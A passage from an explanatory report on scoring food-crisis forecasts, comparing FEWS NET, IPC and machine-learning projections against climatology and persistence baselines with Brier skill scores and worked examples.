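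Pass marks can encourage dishonest forecasts at any sample size. In Mason's example, a forecaster will receive a bonus for a Brier score below 0.1 over ten days. After nine days the score is 0.11, and the forecaster believes the chance of the event on the last day is 20 percent. An honest forecast gives a final score of 0.103 if the event doesn't happen and 0.163 if it does, so the bonus is lost either way. A forecast of zero gives 0.099 if the event doesn't happen, so the forecaster would expect an 80 percent chance of winning the bonus. A donor who funded only forecasting systems with positive skill would create the same incentive.

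### The same forecasts against two climatologies

Published work on food crises shows how much a skill score depends on the choice of reference. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) tests machine-learning models on FEWS NET's classifications of 3,911 districts in 28 countries from January 2011 to February 2024, and separately on the IPC/CH record. The models forecast whether a district will be in Phase 3 or worse three, six or nine months ahead. The dataset has 83 variables covering rainfall, vegetation, food prices, conflict, displacement, disasters and population.

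The researchers set aside a four-month window, trained each model on all the data before it, and forecast the cases inside it. They then moved the window forward four months, added the period just tested to the training data, and repeated the process. Four months was long enough for every window to contain at least one round of FEWS NET assessments. They chose each model's settings using three other four-month windows within the training data, so the test outcomes never influenced the choice. In a typical FEWS NET window, they trained the model on about 52,000 cases and tested it on about 2,300 new ones in 14 countries.

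The study breaks down the three-month FEWS NET results by country for one model, which combines hundreds of small decision trees. Over all 45,515 test cases, the Brier score was 0.094, and 25.6 percent of the cases were in Phase 3 or worse. Always forecasting a probability of 25.6 percent would have scored 0.190, so the model's skill against this pooled climatology is 0.51, an apparent halving of the error.

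But the base rate was 96.4 percent in Yemen and 0.4 percent in Burundi, and no informed person would have forecast 25.6 percent for both. The table below uses each country's own base rate as the reference. The study reports the number of cases, the base rates and the model's Brier scores. The reference scores and the skill are recalculated from its rounded figures.

| Country | Cases | Phase 3 or worse | Model's Brier score | Country base rate's Brier score | Skill |
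|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 5,342 | 9.1% | 0.037 | 0.083 | 0.55 |
| Yemen | 5,747 | 96.4% | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.54 |
| Haiti | 656 | 50.0% | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Ethiopia | 393 | 39.2% | 0.166 | 0.238 | 0.30 |
| DR Congo | 2,340 | 22.0% | 0.122 | 0.172 | 0.29 |
| Madagascar | 176 | 8.5% | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.25 |
| Nigeria | 10,622 | 6.5% | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.24 |
| Cameroon | 638 | 19.4% | 0.123 | 0.156 | 0.21 |
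| Niger | 639 | 7.5% | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.19 |
| Zimbabwe | 688 | 15.4% | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.11 |
| Burkina Faso | 360 | 14.7% | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Mozambique | 2,322 | 9.4% | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.05 |
| Sudan | 1,059 | 25.2% | 0.182 | 0.188 | 0.03 |
| Mauritania | 68 | 19.1% | 0.156 | 0.155 | −0.01 |
| South Sudan | 810 | 91.6% | 0.082 | 0.077 | −0.07 |
| Somalia | 1,332 | 35.5% | 0.265 | 0.229 | −0.16 |
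| Guatemala | 770 | 16.5% | 0.163 | 0.138 | −0.18 |
| Malawi | 3,752 | 9.8% | 0.116 | 0.088 | −0.31 |
| Chad | 972 | 5.3% | 0.070 | 0.050 | −0.39 |
| Afghanistan | 4,448 | 29.3% | 0.290 | 0.207 | −0.40 |
| Mali | 890 | 2.8% | 0.070 | 0.027 | −1.6 |
| Burundi | 1,491 | 0.4% | 0.019 | 0.004 | −3.8 |
| All, weighted by cases | 45,515 | 25.6% | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.04 |

The reference score falls from 0.190 to 0.098 and the skill from 0.51 to 0.04. In nine of the 22 countries the model did worse than the country's base rate, though Mauritania's result is too close to zero to mean much. In Afghanistan and Somalia it also did worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent would have. Without Afghanistan, the overall skill would be 0.15.

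Each country's base rate was calculated from the whole test period, including the years after any given forecast, so it used information a real forecaster would not have had. A climatology built only from past data would have scored worse, raising the model's skill. If every country's past frequency had missed its test-period frequency by ten percentage points, the reference score would have been 0.108 and the skill 0.13. The model also used some later information, because the researchers filled gaps in the price data with later values, but they expect the effect to be minor. The skill against a country climatology built from past data alone is therefore probably above 0.04, but only a very poor climatology would bring it near 0.51.

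Another model in the study, TabPFN, had a better mean Brier score across the test windows than the decision trees, 0.08 against 0.10. A pooled score of 0.08 would mean a skill of about 0.18 against the country base rates. The study's main comparison is with persistence, not with either climatology.

The IPC/CH record has the same problem in a more extreme form. The decision-tree model's pooled Brier score there was 0.109 on a base rate of 40 percent, which gives a skill of 0.55. In Haiti, however, 99.6 percent of cases were in Phase 3 or worse, so a Brier score of 0.032 gives a skill of about −7. The model ranked Haiti's cases almost perfectly by risk, but its probabilities were a little too far from 100 percent, and always forecasting a crisis would almost never have been wrong.

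### Where the extra skill comes from

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate the general effect with an imaginary planet that has two small islands in a global ocean. Nobody there can forecast the weather, so the best available forecast is each island's long-run distribution of temperatures. One island is warmer, and the event being forecast is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days of random weather and equally random forecasts, and calculated the Brier skill score against the event's combined frequency for both islands, which is 50 percent. The skill should have been zero, but it rose steadily as they moved the two climates apart.

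If the event happens on 84 percent of days on the warm island and 16 percent on the cold one, a forecaster who states those two numbers every day has a Brier score of 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134. The combined climatology scores 0.25, so this forecaster has a skill of 0.46 against it despite knowing nothing about tomorrow's weather.

Pooling the FEWS NET countries causes the same problem as pooling the islands. A forecast that gave only each country's base rate, for every district and month, would have a skill of 0.49 against the pooled climatology. The model, which uses data on rain, prices and conflict, has a skill of 0.51. Hamill and Juras recommend checking that climatological forecasts receive a skill of zero before trusting any other result from the same calculation, and the pooled calculation fails that check.

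Replacing the pooled reference with local ones removes this false skill, but the cases still don't count equally. Places where the outcome is more uncertain contribute more to the reference score and so have more weight in the combined skill. Afghanistan has 10 percent of the FEWS NET cases but 21 percent of the reference error, whereas Nigeria has 23 percent of the cases and 14 percent of the error. In another experiment, Hamill and Juras used worthless forecasts for one island and very good ones for the other. As they made the second island's temperatures more variable, the combined skill rose towards that island's, although the quality of each island's forecasts had barely changed.

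To fix this, they calculate a skill score for each place and average the scores, weighted by the number of cases. They acknowledge that this average is sensitive to outliers. For the FEWS NET countries it is about −0.01. Burundi, with 3 percent of the cases, lowers it by 0.12 because of six crises in 1,491 cases. The ratio of total errors, which gave 0.04, seems the better summary for food crises, with the country scores listed beside it.

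Hamill and Juras also suggest redefining the event so that it has the same frequency everywhere. For example, "warmer than the island's median" has a 50 percent chance on both islands. This works for temperature or rainfall. The equivalent for a food crisis would be "a phase worse than usual for the district", but a relief agency needs to know whether people are in Phase 3, which may be the usual condition in Yemen.

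The distortion also appears in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of American rain forecasts with the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts, and got about 0.415 when they pooled all locations across the country. When they instead grouped locations by how often heavy rain fell and averaged the groups' scores, they got about 0.28.

### Building a climatology that someone could have used

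A reference forecast should be one that a reasonable person could have issued on the day of the forecast. That rules out the test period's own base rate but leaves several choices. The invented district from the first section shows how much the choice matters. Its forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of crisis in June and the crisis happened, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.09. The district had been in crisis in 6 of its last 15 classifications. Suppose that FEWS NET classifies it three times a year, that four of the six crises fell in the last five Junes, and that the national crisis rate is 25 percent.

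| Climatology | Probability for June | Its Brier score | Skill of the 70 percent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, all seasons | 25% | 0.5625 | 0.84 |
| District, all seasons | 40% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| District, June only | 80% | 0.04 | −1.25 |
| District, June only, smoothed towards 40% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.44 |

A single case can't establish the forecaster's skill, but the spread shows that an evaluator could get almost any result by choosing the climatology afterwards.

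A district climatology is harder to beat than a country one. This is always true if the frequencies come from the test period itself, because dividing cases into finer groups can only lower the variance within the groups. The decision-tree model's skill would be 0.04 or less against each district's own test-period frequency. Many districts never change category, and a district climatology gets these nearly right. In the study, the model's average Brier score was 0.10 on all districts but 0.17 on those that had changed at least once.

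There are few past classifications from which to estimate a climatology. FEWS NET has published three or four a year since 2011, which makes about 40 to 50 for a district with complete records and far fewer for many others. If the past contains M independent cases, the error in the estimated frequency adds an average of b(1 − b) ÷ M to the reference score. With 15 cases and a true rate of 40 percent, that is 0.016, which would give a forecaster with no information an apparent skill of about 0.06. Successive classifications during one drought aren't independent, so the increase in the reference score is larger than the number of classifications would suggest.

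Climatology should be calculated separately for each season, because hunger in farming areas usually peaks before the harvest and a forecast shouldn't get credit for skill just for reproducing that pattern. But splitting the record by season makes the samples even smaller. A district with 45 FEWS NET classifications has about 15 for each season, so one extra crisis moves that season's estimated crisis frequency by almost seven percentage points.

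**Smoothing** combines a district's record with its country's, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose between them. If k of a district's n past cases were crises and the country's rate is c, the estimate is (k + mc) ÷ (n + m), where m is the number of imaginary cases added at the country's rate. The longer a district's record, the closer the estimate is to the district's own frequency. The table's last row uses the same formula with m = 5 and the district's all-season rate of 40 percent in place of c, which gives (4 + 5 × 0.4) ÷ (5 + 5) = 0.6. An evaluator can choose the m that would have given the best Brier score in earlier years.

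Smoothing is essential where a district has never had a crisis. Its raw frequency is zero, so until a crisis occurs, the reference's Brier score is also zero, and the skill score is undefined because it divides by that score. If the district has had no crises in 15 cases, the country's rate is 6 percent and m is 10, the smoothed estimate is 2.4 percent. Its Brier score in a season without a crisis is 0.0006, which is small but above zero, so skill can be calculated.

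When the record is short, evaluators often keep the climatology separate from the case being scored by leaving out one case at a time and calculating the frequency from the rest. For the district with 6 crises in 15 cases, the forecast is 5 in 14 when the omitted case is a crisis and 6 in 14 when it isn't. Because the forecast is lower when a crisis occurs, the climatology's Brier score rises from 0.240 to 0.276. A forecaster who scored 0.25 on those 15 cases would have a skill of −0.04 against the full-sample frequency and 0.09 against the leave-one-out version. Hamill and Juras warn about the full-sample frequency, which can understate skill in small samples because it fits the outcomes it was calculated from too well.

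Leaving out one record is also not enough if its neighbours are copies. Machefer and colleagues built their dataset by repeating each IPC/CH phase for every month of its validity, so a six-month analysis appears six times. Leaving out June would still keep May and July, which have the same phase from the same meeting. The evaluator has to leave out at least the whole validity period, and preferably the whole season. Repeating phases by month also gives longer analyses more weight, whereas the FEWS NET phases enter only for the month of the assessment.

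Mason describes an alternative that he calls a retroactive forecast, in which the model starts with only the earliest cases, forecasts the next ones and then adds them to its training data. The study of FEWS NET forecasts tests its models this way, and a climatology can follow the same steps, using only the classifications published by the date of each forecast. Mason cautions that the early forecasts come from short records and may make a system look worse than it will be later. The early climatology also comes from short records, so its errors may make the model look more skillful than it is.

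The climatology has to come from the same record as the outcomes used to score the forecast. If an evaluator used Afghanistan's FEWS NET base rate to predict its IPC/CH outcomes, that reference would have a Brier score of 0.461, and the model's score of 0.087 would look like a skill of 0.81. The model's skill against the IPC/CH base rate is −0.03.

The *Probabilistic Monthly and Seasonal Outlook*, a rainfall forecast from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA that supports FEWS NET's work, states its reference openly. It gives the chance that a season's rainfall will be in the driest, middle or wettest third of the observed record for 1993–2016. The thirds are local, as Hamill and Juras recommend. NOAA colours the map white where the forecast equals the climatological odds and issues no forecast for places where at least 10 percent of years are completely dry. It tests skill by leaving out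 one year at a time.

### When crises become more common

A fixed base period is simple and stable, but it goes out of date. Barnston et al. (2010) found that seasonal temperature forecasts had more skill than rainfall forecasts partly because they correctly gave warm seasons higher odds as the climate warmed. Whether that counts as skill depends on what forecast users already knew.

For food crises the effect could be large. Suppose 20 percent of cases in a country were crises in 2011–2015, 30 percent in 2016–2020 and 40 percent in 2021–2025. A forecaster who can't tell one district from another and says 40 percent for every district in the last period has a Brier score of 0.24. The skill is 0.14 against the climatology of 2011–2015, 0.09 against that of the whole decade before the test, and 0.04 against that of 2016–2020. All of this skill comes from the trend. A rolling window, which always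 uses the latest few years, removes most of this credit but gives a noisier estimate.

The FEWS NET data contain an apparent rise of this kind. In the study's full dataset, the median share of crises was 10 percent in the training data and 21 percent in the test windows. When the base rate is 21 percent, a climatology of 10 percent scores 0.178, while the hindsight value of 21 percent scores 0.166. But among records with no missing data, the share fell from 40 percent in training to 28 percent in testing. Changes in which countries and districts are recorded can shift the base rate as much as changes in hunger can. Evaluators should therefore estimate trends within countries, not from the pooled total.

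The most defensible climatology for a Phase 3 forecast is probably the district's frequency of Phase 3 in that season, smoothed towards the national frequency. Both frequencies should come from the last several years of classifications available when the forecast was issued. The evaluator should choose how many years to use and how much to smooth before seeing the test results. Repeating the calculation with a longer period would show whether the conclusion depends on the number of years.

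### Is climatology too harsh a reference?

The meteorologist Simon Mason argued in 2004 that climatology can be too harsh a baseline. According to Jolliffe and Stephenson's account of his argument, many forecasts with no skill have negative Brier skill scores against climatology, so a forecast with some skill can score near zero and look unimpressive. Suppose someone labels the 100 districts at random, giving 60 of them a 10 percent chance and the other 40 a 70 percent chance. The expected Brier score is 0.308, which is a skill of −0.39 against climatology. The real forecaster's Brier score is 0.178, which is a skill of 0.42 against random labels, compared with 0.195 against climatology.

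Mason proposed a reference that depends on the forecasts, so that no unskilled forecaster would expect a negative score. Jolliffe and Stephenson object that a positive score would then no longer show skill. They also prove that a score that averages a separate penalty for each case cannot be both proper and equitable, where equitable means that every unskilled forecast has the same expected score. They choose propriety. In a 2008 review, Mason no longer treats equitability as important for probability forecasts. Random labels and a constant base rate are equally uninformative, but the base rate deserves the better score because only it is reliable.

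The rest of the objection is sound. A negative skill score means that a user who took the probabilities at face value would have done better with climatology, but the forecasts may still separate high-risk places from low-risk ones, as the Niamey rain forecasts and the model in Haiti did. An agency can split the skill score into its resolution and reliability parts to decide whether to recalibrate such a system or abandon it. Siegert shows that the split also works with references other than the sample's base rate, so an evaluator can use it with a district climatology.

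Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest either comparing a forecast with the best unskilled forecast, or dropping the word "skill" and publishing the competing systems' scores. For the FEWS NET test, those scores are 0.094 for the model, 0.098 for the country base rates and 0.190 for the pooled base rate.

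## Do existing forecasts beat the assumption that nothing will change?

A few months ahead, persistence is often harder to beat than climatology, because a district's latest assessment already reflects a failed harvest or a war, whereas a past frequency does not. In *Stochastic Modeling of Food Insecurity*, Wang, Andree and colleagues (2020) modelled food insecurity in 15 sub-Saharan countries between 2009 and 2019 and found that it depended on its own past.

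### Persistence weakens with lead time

Suppose 25 of 100 districts are in crisis. Four months later, 20 of the 25 are still in crisis (80 percent) and 5 of the other 75 have entered crisis (6.7 percent), so the total is again 25. A persistence forecast assigns a 100 percent chance of crisis to the first 25 districts and zero to the rest. It is wrong about 10 districts, so its Brier score is 0.100. A climatological forecast of 25 percent for every district scores 0.188.

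If districts keep entering and leaving crisis at the same rates, the scores at longer lead times are:

| Forecast | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Climatology (25% everywhere) | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Frequency given the latest status | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.158 |

Persistence is much better than climatology at four months, slightly better at eight and worse at twelve. As long as the base rate is steady, persistence beats climatology whenever the chance of crisis is more than 50 percentage points higher in districts that are now in crisis than in the others. The gap is 73 points at four months (80 minus 6.7), 54 at eight and 39 at twelve.

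The forecast in the last row accounts for the gap. It gives each district the frequency of crisis among districts with the same latest status, which at four months is 80 percent for districts in crisis and 6.7 percent for the rest. This is also a weighted average of the other two forecasts, with a weight of 0.733 on the latest status and 0.267 on the base rate. A district in crisis gets 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.25 = 0.80, and a district outside crisis gets 0.267 × 0.25 = 0.067.

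Meteorologists have known for decades that such a combination is more accurate than climatology or persistence alone. Murphy (1992) complained in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that this had barely affected how people verified forecasts, although they generally agreed that the most accurate naive method should be the reference. He expected many published skill scores to fall if evaluators adopted the combination. In the example, a system that scored 0.095 at four months would have a skill of 0.49 against climatology, 0.05 against persistence and −0.10 against the combination.

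An evaluator can improve the combination by replacing the national 25 percent with the district's own seasonal climatology. This helps because a Yemeni district that has just left crisis will probably return to it, while a district in Burundi that is outside crisis will almost certainly stay out. The evaluator then has to re-estimate the weight on the latest status, because part of the 73-point gap comes from permanent differences between districts.

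A persistence forecast may use only a phase that was known on the day of the forecast. Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2024) applied this rule strictly in *Predicting Food‐Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*. FEWS NET published assessments three times a year during their test period, so for lead times beyond three months their persistence forecast had to use the assessment before the last one.

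### Scoring a projection that has no probability

The simplest way to score a FEWS NET or IPC phase projection is to treat it as certain, so that "Phase 3" means a 100 percent chance of crisis and "Phase 2" means a zero percent chance. The squared error is then 0 when the projection is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the Brier score equals the share of wrong projections. A persistence forecast is scored the same way, which is why 10 errors in 100 districts gave a Brier score of 0.100.

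Treating each projection as a certainty is harsh on the agencies, which publish the most likely phase and don't claim to be certain of it. Suppose 40 percent of Phase 4 projections come true. Those projections have a Brier score of 0.60 for the event "Phase 4" if they are treated as certainties, and 0.24 if each is treated as a 40 percent chance. It is therefore fairer to replace each projection with the frequency at which similar projections came true.

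Persistence deserves the same treatment. In the example, changing its forecasts from 100 and 0 percent to 80 and 6.7 percent lowers its score from 0.100 to 0.087. To see how projections compare, suppose that analysts also issued a projection for each of the 100 districts:

| Status when the analysts issued the projection | Projection | Districts | In crisis four months later | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
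| In crisis | Crisis | 22 | 19 | 86% |
| In crisis | No crisis | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Not in crisis | Crisis | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Not in crisis | No crisis | 71 | 3 | 4% |

The projections were wrong in 3 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 9 districts, so they score 0.09 when treated as certainties. Replacing the certainties with the frequencies in the last column lowers the score to 0.071. The skill against persistence is 0.10 if both forecasts are certainties and 0.18 if both are frequencies. Mixing the two methods distorts the skill, giving 0.29 if only the projections are frequencies and −0.04 if only persistence is.

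The frequencies must come from earlier data, as with a climatology. Suppose each of ten independent projections has an even chance of coming true. If the evaluator uses the share that came true as the forecast for those same ten, the expected Brier score is 0.225. If the evaluator applies that share to new cases, the expected score is 0.275. A forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25 on both the original and the new cases.

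They must also come from the same agency. In Somalia, FEWS NET has projected Phase 4 and 5 much more often than the IPC has, so a Phase 4 projection doesn't mean the same thing from both. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* describes a Red Crescent drought plan that relied partly on FEWS NET's projections. The plan had just been triggered in January 2025 when a freeze on US funding shut FEWS NET down, and its partners had to consider using IPC data instead.

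No conversion can recover how sure the analysts were of each projection, because all projections of the same kind get the same frequency.

### FEWS NET's projections against simple rules

*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) compared FEWS NET's projections with three simple rules in 24 African countries and Yemen. It used the reports published every February, June and October since 2016, and checked each near-term projection against the current assessment in the next report. It divided countries into areas by overlaying administrative boundaries on livelihood zones, and counted each area equally, whatever its population.

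| Forecast | Share of areas with the right phase |
|---|---|
| FEWS NET's near-term projection | 78% |
| The latest phase continues | 76% |
| The worse of the last two phases | 74% |
| The phase in the same season last year | 67% |

FEWS NET was wrong for 22 percent of areas and persistence for 24 percent, so FEWS NET's skill is 1 − 0.22 ÷ 0.24, or 0.08. These scores count any wrong phase as an error, so confusing Phases 1 and 2 counts as much as confusing Phases 2 and 3. The skill for predicting crises (Phase 3 or worse) could be higher or lower.

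Repeating last year's phase was right only nine percentage points less often than repeating the latest one, which shows that most areas change little even over a year. It was also less dependable, with an accuracy of 53 percent in its worst period.

FEWS NET's accuracy was about 92 percent in Uganda and Cameroon, 60 percent in South Sudan and 57 percent in Somalia. These figures mostly reflect how stable the countries are. Uganda is food secure most of the time, so assuming no change would also be right there almost every time. An accuracy of 57 percent in a volatile country may represent more skill than 92 percent in Uganda. Heavy rain and floods after a long drought caused many of the errors in Somalia in late 2019. In the summer of 2020, FEWS NET overestimated the near-term effect of COVID-19 and projected Emergency conditions in Yemen and Sudan that did not occur.

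An earlier evaluation, *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021), found a higher accuracy of 84 percent across 25 countries from 2009 to 2020. It used a regular grid of cells, and Bertetti and colleagues object that a grid counts a large area with one phase many times. Backer and Billing also found that accuracy drops sharply as food insecurity gets worse and that FEWS NET tends to project too high a phase.

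Weather and conflict account for much of the error. Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva (2020), in *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions*, examined FEWS NET's record in the Greater Horn of Africa and estimated that uncertainty about the weather mattered twice as much as conflict. The projections were least accurate in seasons with complex weather, such as the El Niño of 2015–16, and in areas with internal conflict. A persistence forecast would also fail when rain or war suddenly changes conditions, so forecasters have the most to gain over it in these periods.

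Busker and colleagues found a clearer advantage over persistence in Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2009 to 2019 and tested it on 2019–2022, treating the phase as a number. They scored forecasts with R², which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the test period's average. R² is therefore a skill score against a climatology known only in hindsight. The model beat persistence and a seasonal average in the pastoral, agro-pastoral and crop-farming areas they studied. FEWS NET's outlooks did about as well as the model in pastoral and agro-pastoral areas and considerably better in crop-farming areas, particularly beyond three months, which implies that they generally beat persistence too.

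The seasonal average had a negative R² in pastoral and agro-pastoral areas, because the drought and other shocks of 2019–2022 made the test years very different from the training years. The simple rules were more competitive in crop-farming areas because food security varied little there. Persistence was relatively strong in those areas at short lead times and the seasonal average at long ones, as in the example of 100 districts. The test covered only about three years, and Busker and colleagues call their results indicative.

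### FEWS NET and the IPC in Somalia

Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026), in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, compared FEWS NET and IPC projections for Somali districts from 2017 to 2025 with later assessments. The projected phase matched the assessed phase in 61.8 percent of cases for FEWS NET and 64.5 percent for the IPC.

That difference does not show that the IPC forecasts better. The FEWS NET projections were for four to eight months ahead, and most of the IPC's were for two to five. The publication schedules also required two pairing rules. The researchers checked each FEWS NET projection against an assessment of the first month it covered, which gave 24 pairs of maps. The IPC's assessments rarely overlap with its projections, so the researchers checked each IPC projection against an assessment that began just after the projection period ended, which gave 12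 pairs. A correct IPC projection could therefore count as an error if conditions changed in the following month.

Both agencies overestimated the phase more often than they underestimated it. FEWS NET's projections were too high in 26.6 percent of cases and too low in 11.6 percent, and the IPC's were too high in 22.0 percent and too low in 13.6 percent. More than nine in ten of the wrong projections were off by a single phase. Accuracy was highest for Phases 1 and 2 and below 50 percent for Phases 3 and 4. When either agency projected Phase 4, the outcome was more often a lower phase than Phase 4. There were too few Phase 5 projections to judge their accuracy.

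The researchers see the high projections as a reasonable precaution, since missing a crisis is worse than preparing for one that doesn't come. Brier would call this hedging, and it makes the projections less useful to anyone who wants to know how likely Phase 4 is. An agency that published probabilities could report its actual estimate, such as 35 percent, and let donors decide whether that is high enough to act on.

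The largest errors, mostly overestimates, came towards the end of major droughts or after them, apparently because the agencies expected the effects to last longer than they did. Persistence would often have made the same mistake, but Seyffer and colleagues did not calculate its score, so we can't tell from their results whether either agency beat it. They also describe their test as one of internal consistency, because an agency's projections and later assessments may rely on the same data and judgement.

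### Machine-learning models against persistence

*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* gives Brier scores for persistence alongside the decision trees and TabPFN, which is a pre-trained neural network. The forecasts are again for three months ahead. The scores are averages over the test windows, first for all districts and then for the districts whose crisis status varied over time:

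| Record and districts | Persistence | Persistence as frequencies (estimate) | TabPFN | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET, all | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| FEWS NET, varying | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| IPC/CH, all | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| IPC/CH, varying | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

On the FEWS NET record, TabPFN had a skill of about 0.20 against persistence and the decision trees had none. The study tested whether differences were consistent across the windows. TabPFN was significantly better than persistence (p below 0.001), but the trees were not (p = 0.495). On the IPC/CH record, both models were significantly better than persistence, with a skill of 0.38 for TabPFN and 0.31 for the trees.

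The researchers point out that this comparison favours the models. Their persistence forecast is always 0 or 1, so its Brier score equals its error rate, whereas the models can lower their scores by giving intermediate probabilities when the outcome is uncertain. Accuracy, which counts only whether each forecast was right, gives a different result on the FEWS NET record. TabPFN and persistence were both right in 90 percent of cases and the trees in 87 percent. On the IPC/CH record, accuracy was 87 percent for TabPFN, 85 percent for the trees and 84 percent for persistence.

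The table's third column estimates what persistence would have scored as frequencies. If persistence has an error rate of e and the base rate is b, and as many districts enter crisis as leave it, the score is

e − e² ÷ (4b(1 − b))

For the 100 districts this is 0.10 − 0.01 ÷ 0.75 = 0.087, as before. The study's base rates are 26 percent for all FEWS NET districts and 42 percent for all IPC/CH districts, which give 0.087 and 0.134. The assumption of equal entries and exits matters little, since the FEWS NET figure would still be between 0.08 and 0.09 if 70 percent of the errors were entries or if 70 percent were exits.

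Against these estimates, TabPFN's skill on the FEWS NET record falls to about 0.08, though it could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.14 because the published score is rounded. The decision trees' skill falls to −0.15, even though their inputs included each district's last known status, from which they could in principle have learned the same frequencies. On the IPC/CH record, the skill is still 0.25 for TabPFN and 0.18 for the trees, so those models added information beyond the latest phase.

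The estimates use frequencies known only in hindsight, which makes persistence look slightly better than it would have in real time. But they assume a single pair of frequencies for all countries, and a reference with separate frequencies for Yemen and Burundi would probably be harder to beat.

Three months is also the lead time at which persistence should perform best. The models' results were stable at six and nine months, so their advantage over persistence is probably larger at those lead times.

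### Scoring only the districts that change

About half of the FEWS NET cases in the study seem to come from districts that never moved into or out of crisis during the record. Persistence can't be wrong there, and any model that gives a probability other than 0 or 1 will have a small error. The researchers therefore focused on the districts that did change, where forecasting is harder. On the FEWS NET record, this raised TabPFN's skill against plain persistence from 0.20 to 0.30 and the trees' skill from zero to 0.15, which made the trees' advantage significant. On the IPC/CH record, persistence had a Brier score of 0.26 in the districts that changed, worse than the 0.249 from always forecasting their base rate of 53 percent.

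Scoring only the districts that changed removes easy cases that reveal little about a forecaster. But it selects districts by what happened later, which nobody knew on the day of the forecast.

Such a selection can make good forecasts look bad. If 100 districts each have an independent 5 percent chance of crisis in each of ten periods, about 60 will have no crisis and drop out. The other 40 will have all of the roughly 50 expected crises in their 400 cases, a frequency of 12.5 percent. On these cases, the correct forecast of 5 percent has a Brier score of 0.115. A forecast of 12.5 percent, which is two and a half times too high, has a better score of 0.109. On the full set of cases, the 5 percent forecast would score better.

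Scoring only the districts that entered crisis is even worse. In the earlier example, an honest forecast of 6.7 percent for each of those five districts gets a Brier score of 0.87, while always predicting a crisis gets a perfect 0.

It is safer to select the hard cases by something known when the forecast was issued. An evaluator could keep only districts whose status had varied in earlier years, or group districts by their current status. In the example, forecasters must predict which of the 75 districts outside crisis will enter one, and always forecasting 6.7 percent scores 0.062. For the 25 districts in crisis, they must predict which will recover, and always forecasting 80 percent scores 0.16. Neither method excludes cases because of their outcomes, so honest forecasts still do best within each group.

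Busker and colleagues separately scored the 153 entries into crisis in their test period. Three months ahead, their model predicted 20 percent of the 96 entries in pastoral areas, between 20 and 50 percent of the 22 in agro-pastoral areas and none of the 35 in crop-farming areas. FEWS NET's outlooks predicted more than a quarter of the entries in crop-farming areas, and up to 65 percent at some lead times. Persistence by definition predicts none. The model gave false alarms in around 5 percent of the pastoral and agro-pastoral cases without an entry. Busker and colleagues counted a warning as wrong if the crisis began one assessment later than forecast, although a relief agency might have found such a warning useful.

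Even a good record of this kind can lose to persistence on the Brier score. Suppose five of the 75 districts outside crisis enter it, and a model predicts 20 percent of entries with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On average it misses four entries and raises 3.5 false alarms, making 7.5 errors where persistence makes 5. But 22 percent of the districts with a warning enter crisis, more than three times the average. If the evaluator uses the observed frequencies as probabilities, 22 percent for districts with a warning and 5.7 percent for the rest, the score is 0.061, slightly better than the 0.062 for a constant forecast of 6.7 percent. The warnings are informative, but they cover so few districts that the skill is only about 0.02.

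Westerveld, van den Homberg and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting transitions in the state of food security with machine learning*, built a model to predict deteriorations and improvements in food security in Ethiopia's livelihood zones one to twelve months ahead. For deteriorations, its F1 score was at least twice that of the best baseline, a "dummy" classifier that guesses without using the data on rain, prices or conflict. The F1 score combines the share of warnings that come true with the share of events that had a warning.

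The model's average F1 score was 0.61 at seven months and 0.51 at three, so it apparently did better further ahead. This may be partly because more zones change phase in seven months than in three, and F1 tends to rise when the event is more common. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report a similar pattern across places. FEWS NET's projections of moves into crisis tended to be more accurate where such moves were more frequent. Analysts may have understood the causes better there, but the higher frequency alone could also explain some of the difference.

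## How should the Brier score be read when the event is as rare as Famine?

More than 11,000 of the FEWS NET test cases in the previous sections were in Phase 3 or worse, but Famine is so rare that all recorded Famines fit in a short table. The IPC fact sheet lists the Famines confirmed up to October 2024, and WFP's *Food and nutrition crisis deepens across Sudan* names the areas added that December. The *Global Report on Food Crises* (FAO and WFP, 2026) covers 2025, the first year with Famine in two countries or territories since IPC reporting began. World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2025) also counts north-east Nigeria in 2016, which the IPC's list leaves out.

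| Date of finding | Country or territory | Areas in Famine |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Somalia | Balcad and Cadale districts; displaced people in the Afgoye corridor and Mogadishu |
| November 2016, in retrospect | Nigeria | Part of the north-east (not on the IPC's list) |
| February 2017 | South Sudan | Leer and Mayendit counties |
| Late 2020 | South Sudan | Four payams (sub-districts) of Pibor county |
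| July 2024 | Sudan | Zamzam camp |
| December 2024 | Sudan | Zamzam still; Abu Shouk and Al Salam camps; residents and displaced people in the Western Nuba Mountains |
| August 2025 | Gaza Strip | Gaza Governorate |
| September 2025 | Sudan | El Fasher and Kadugli |

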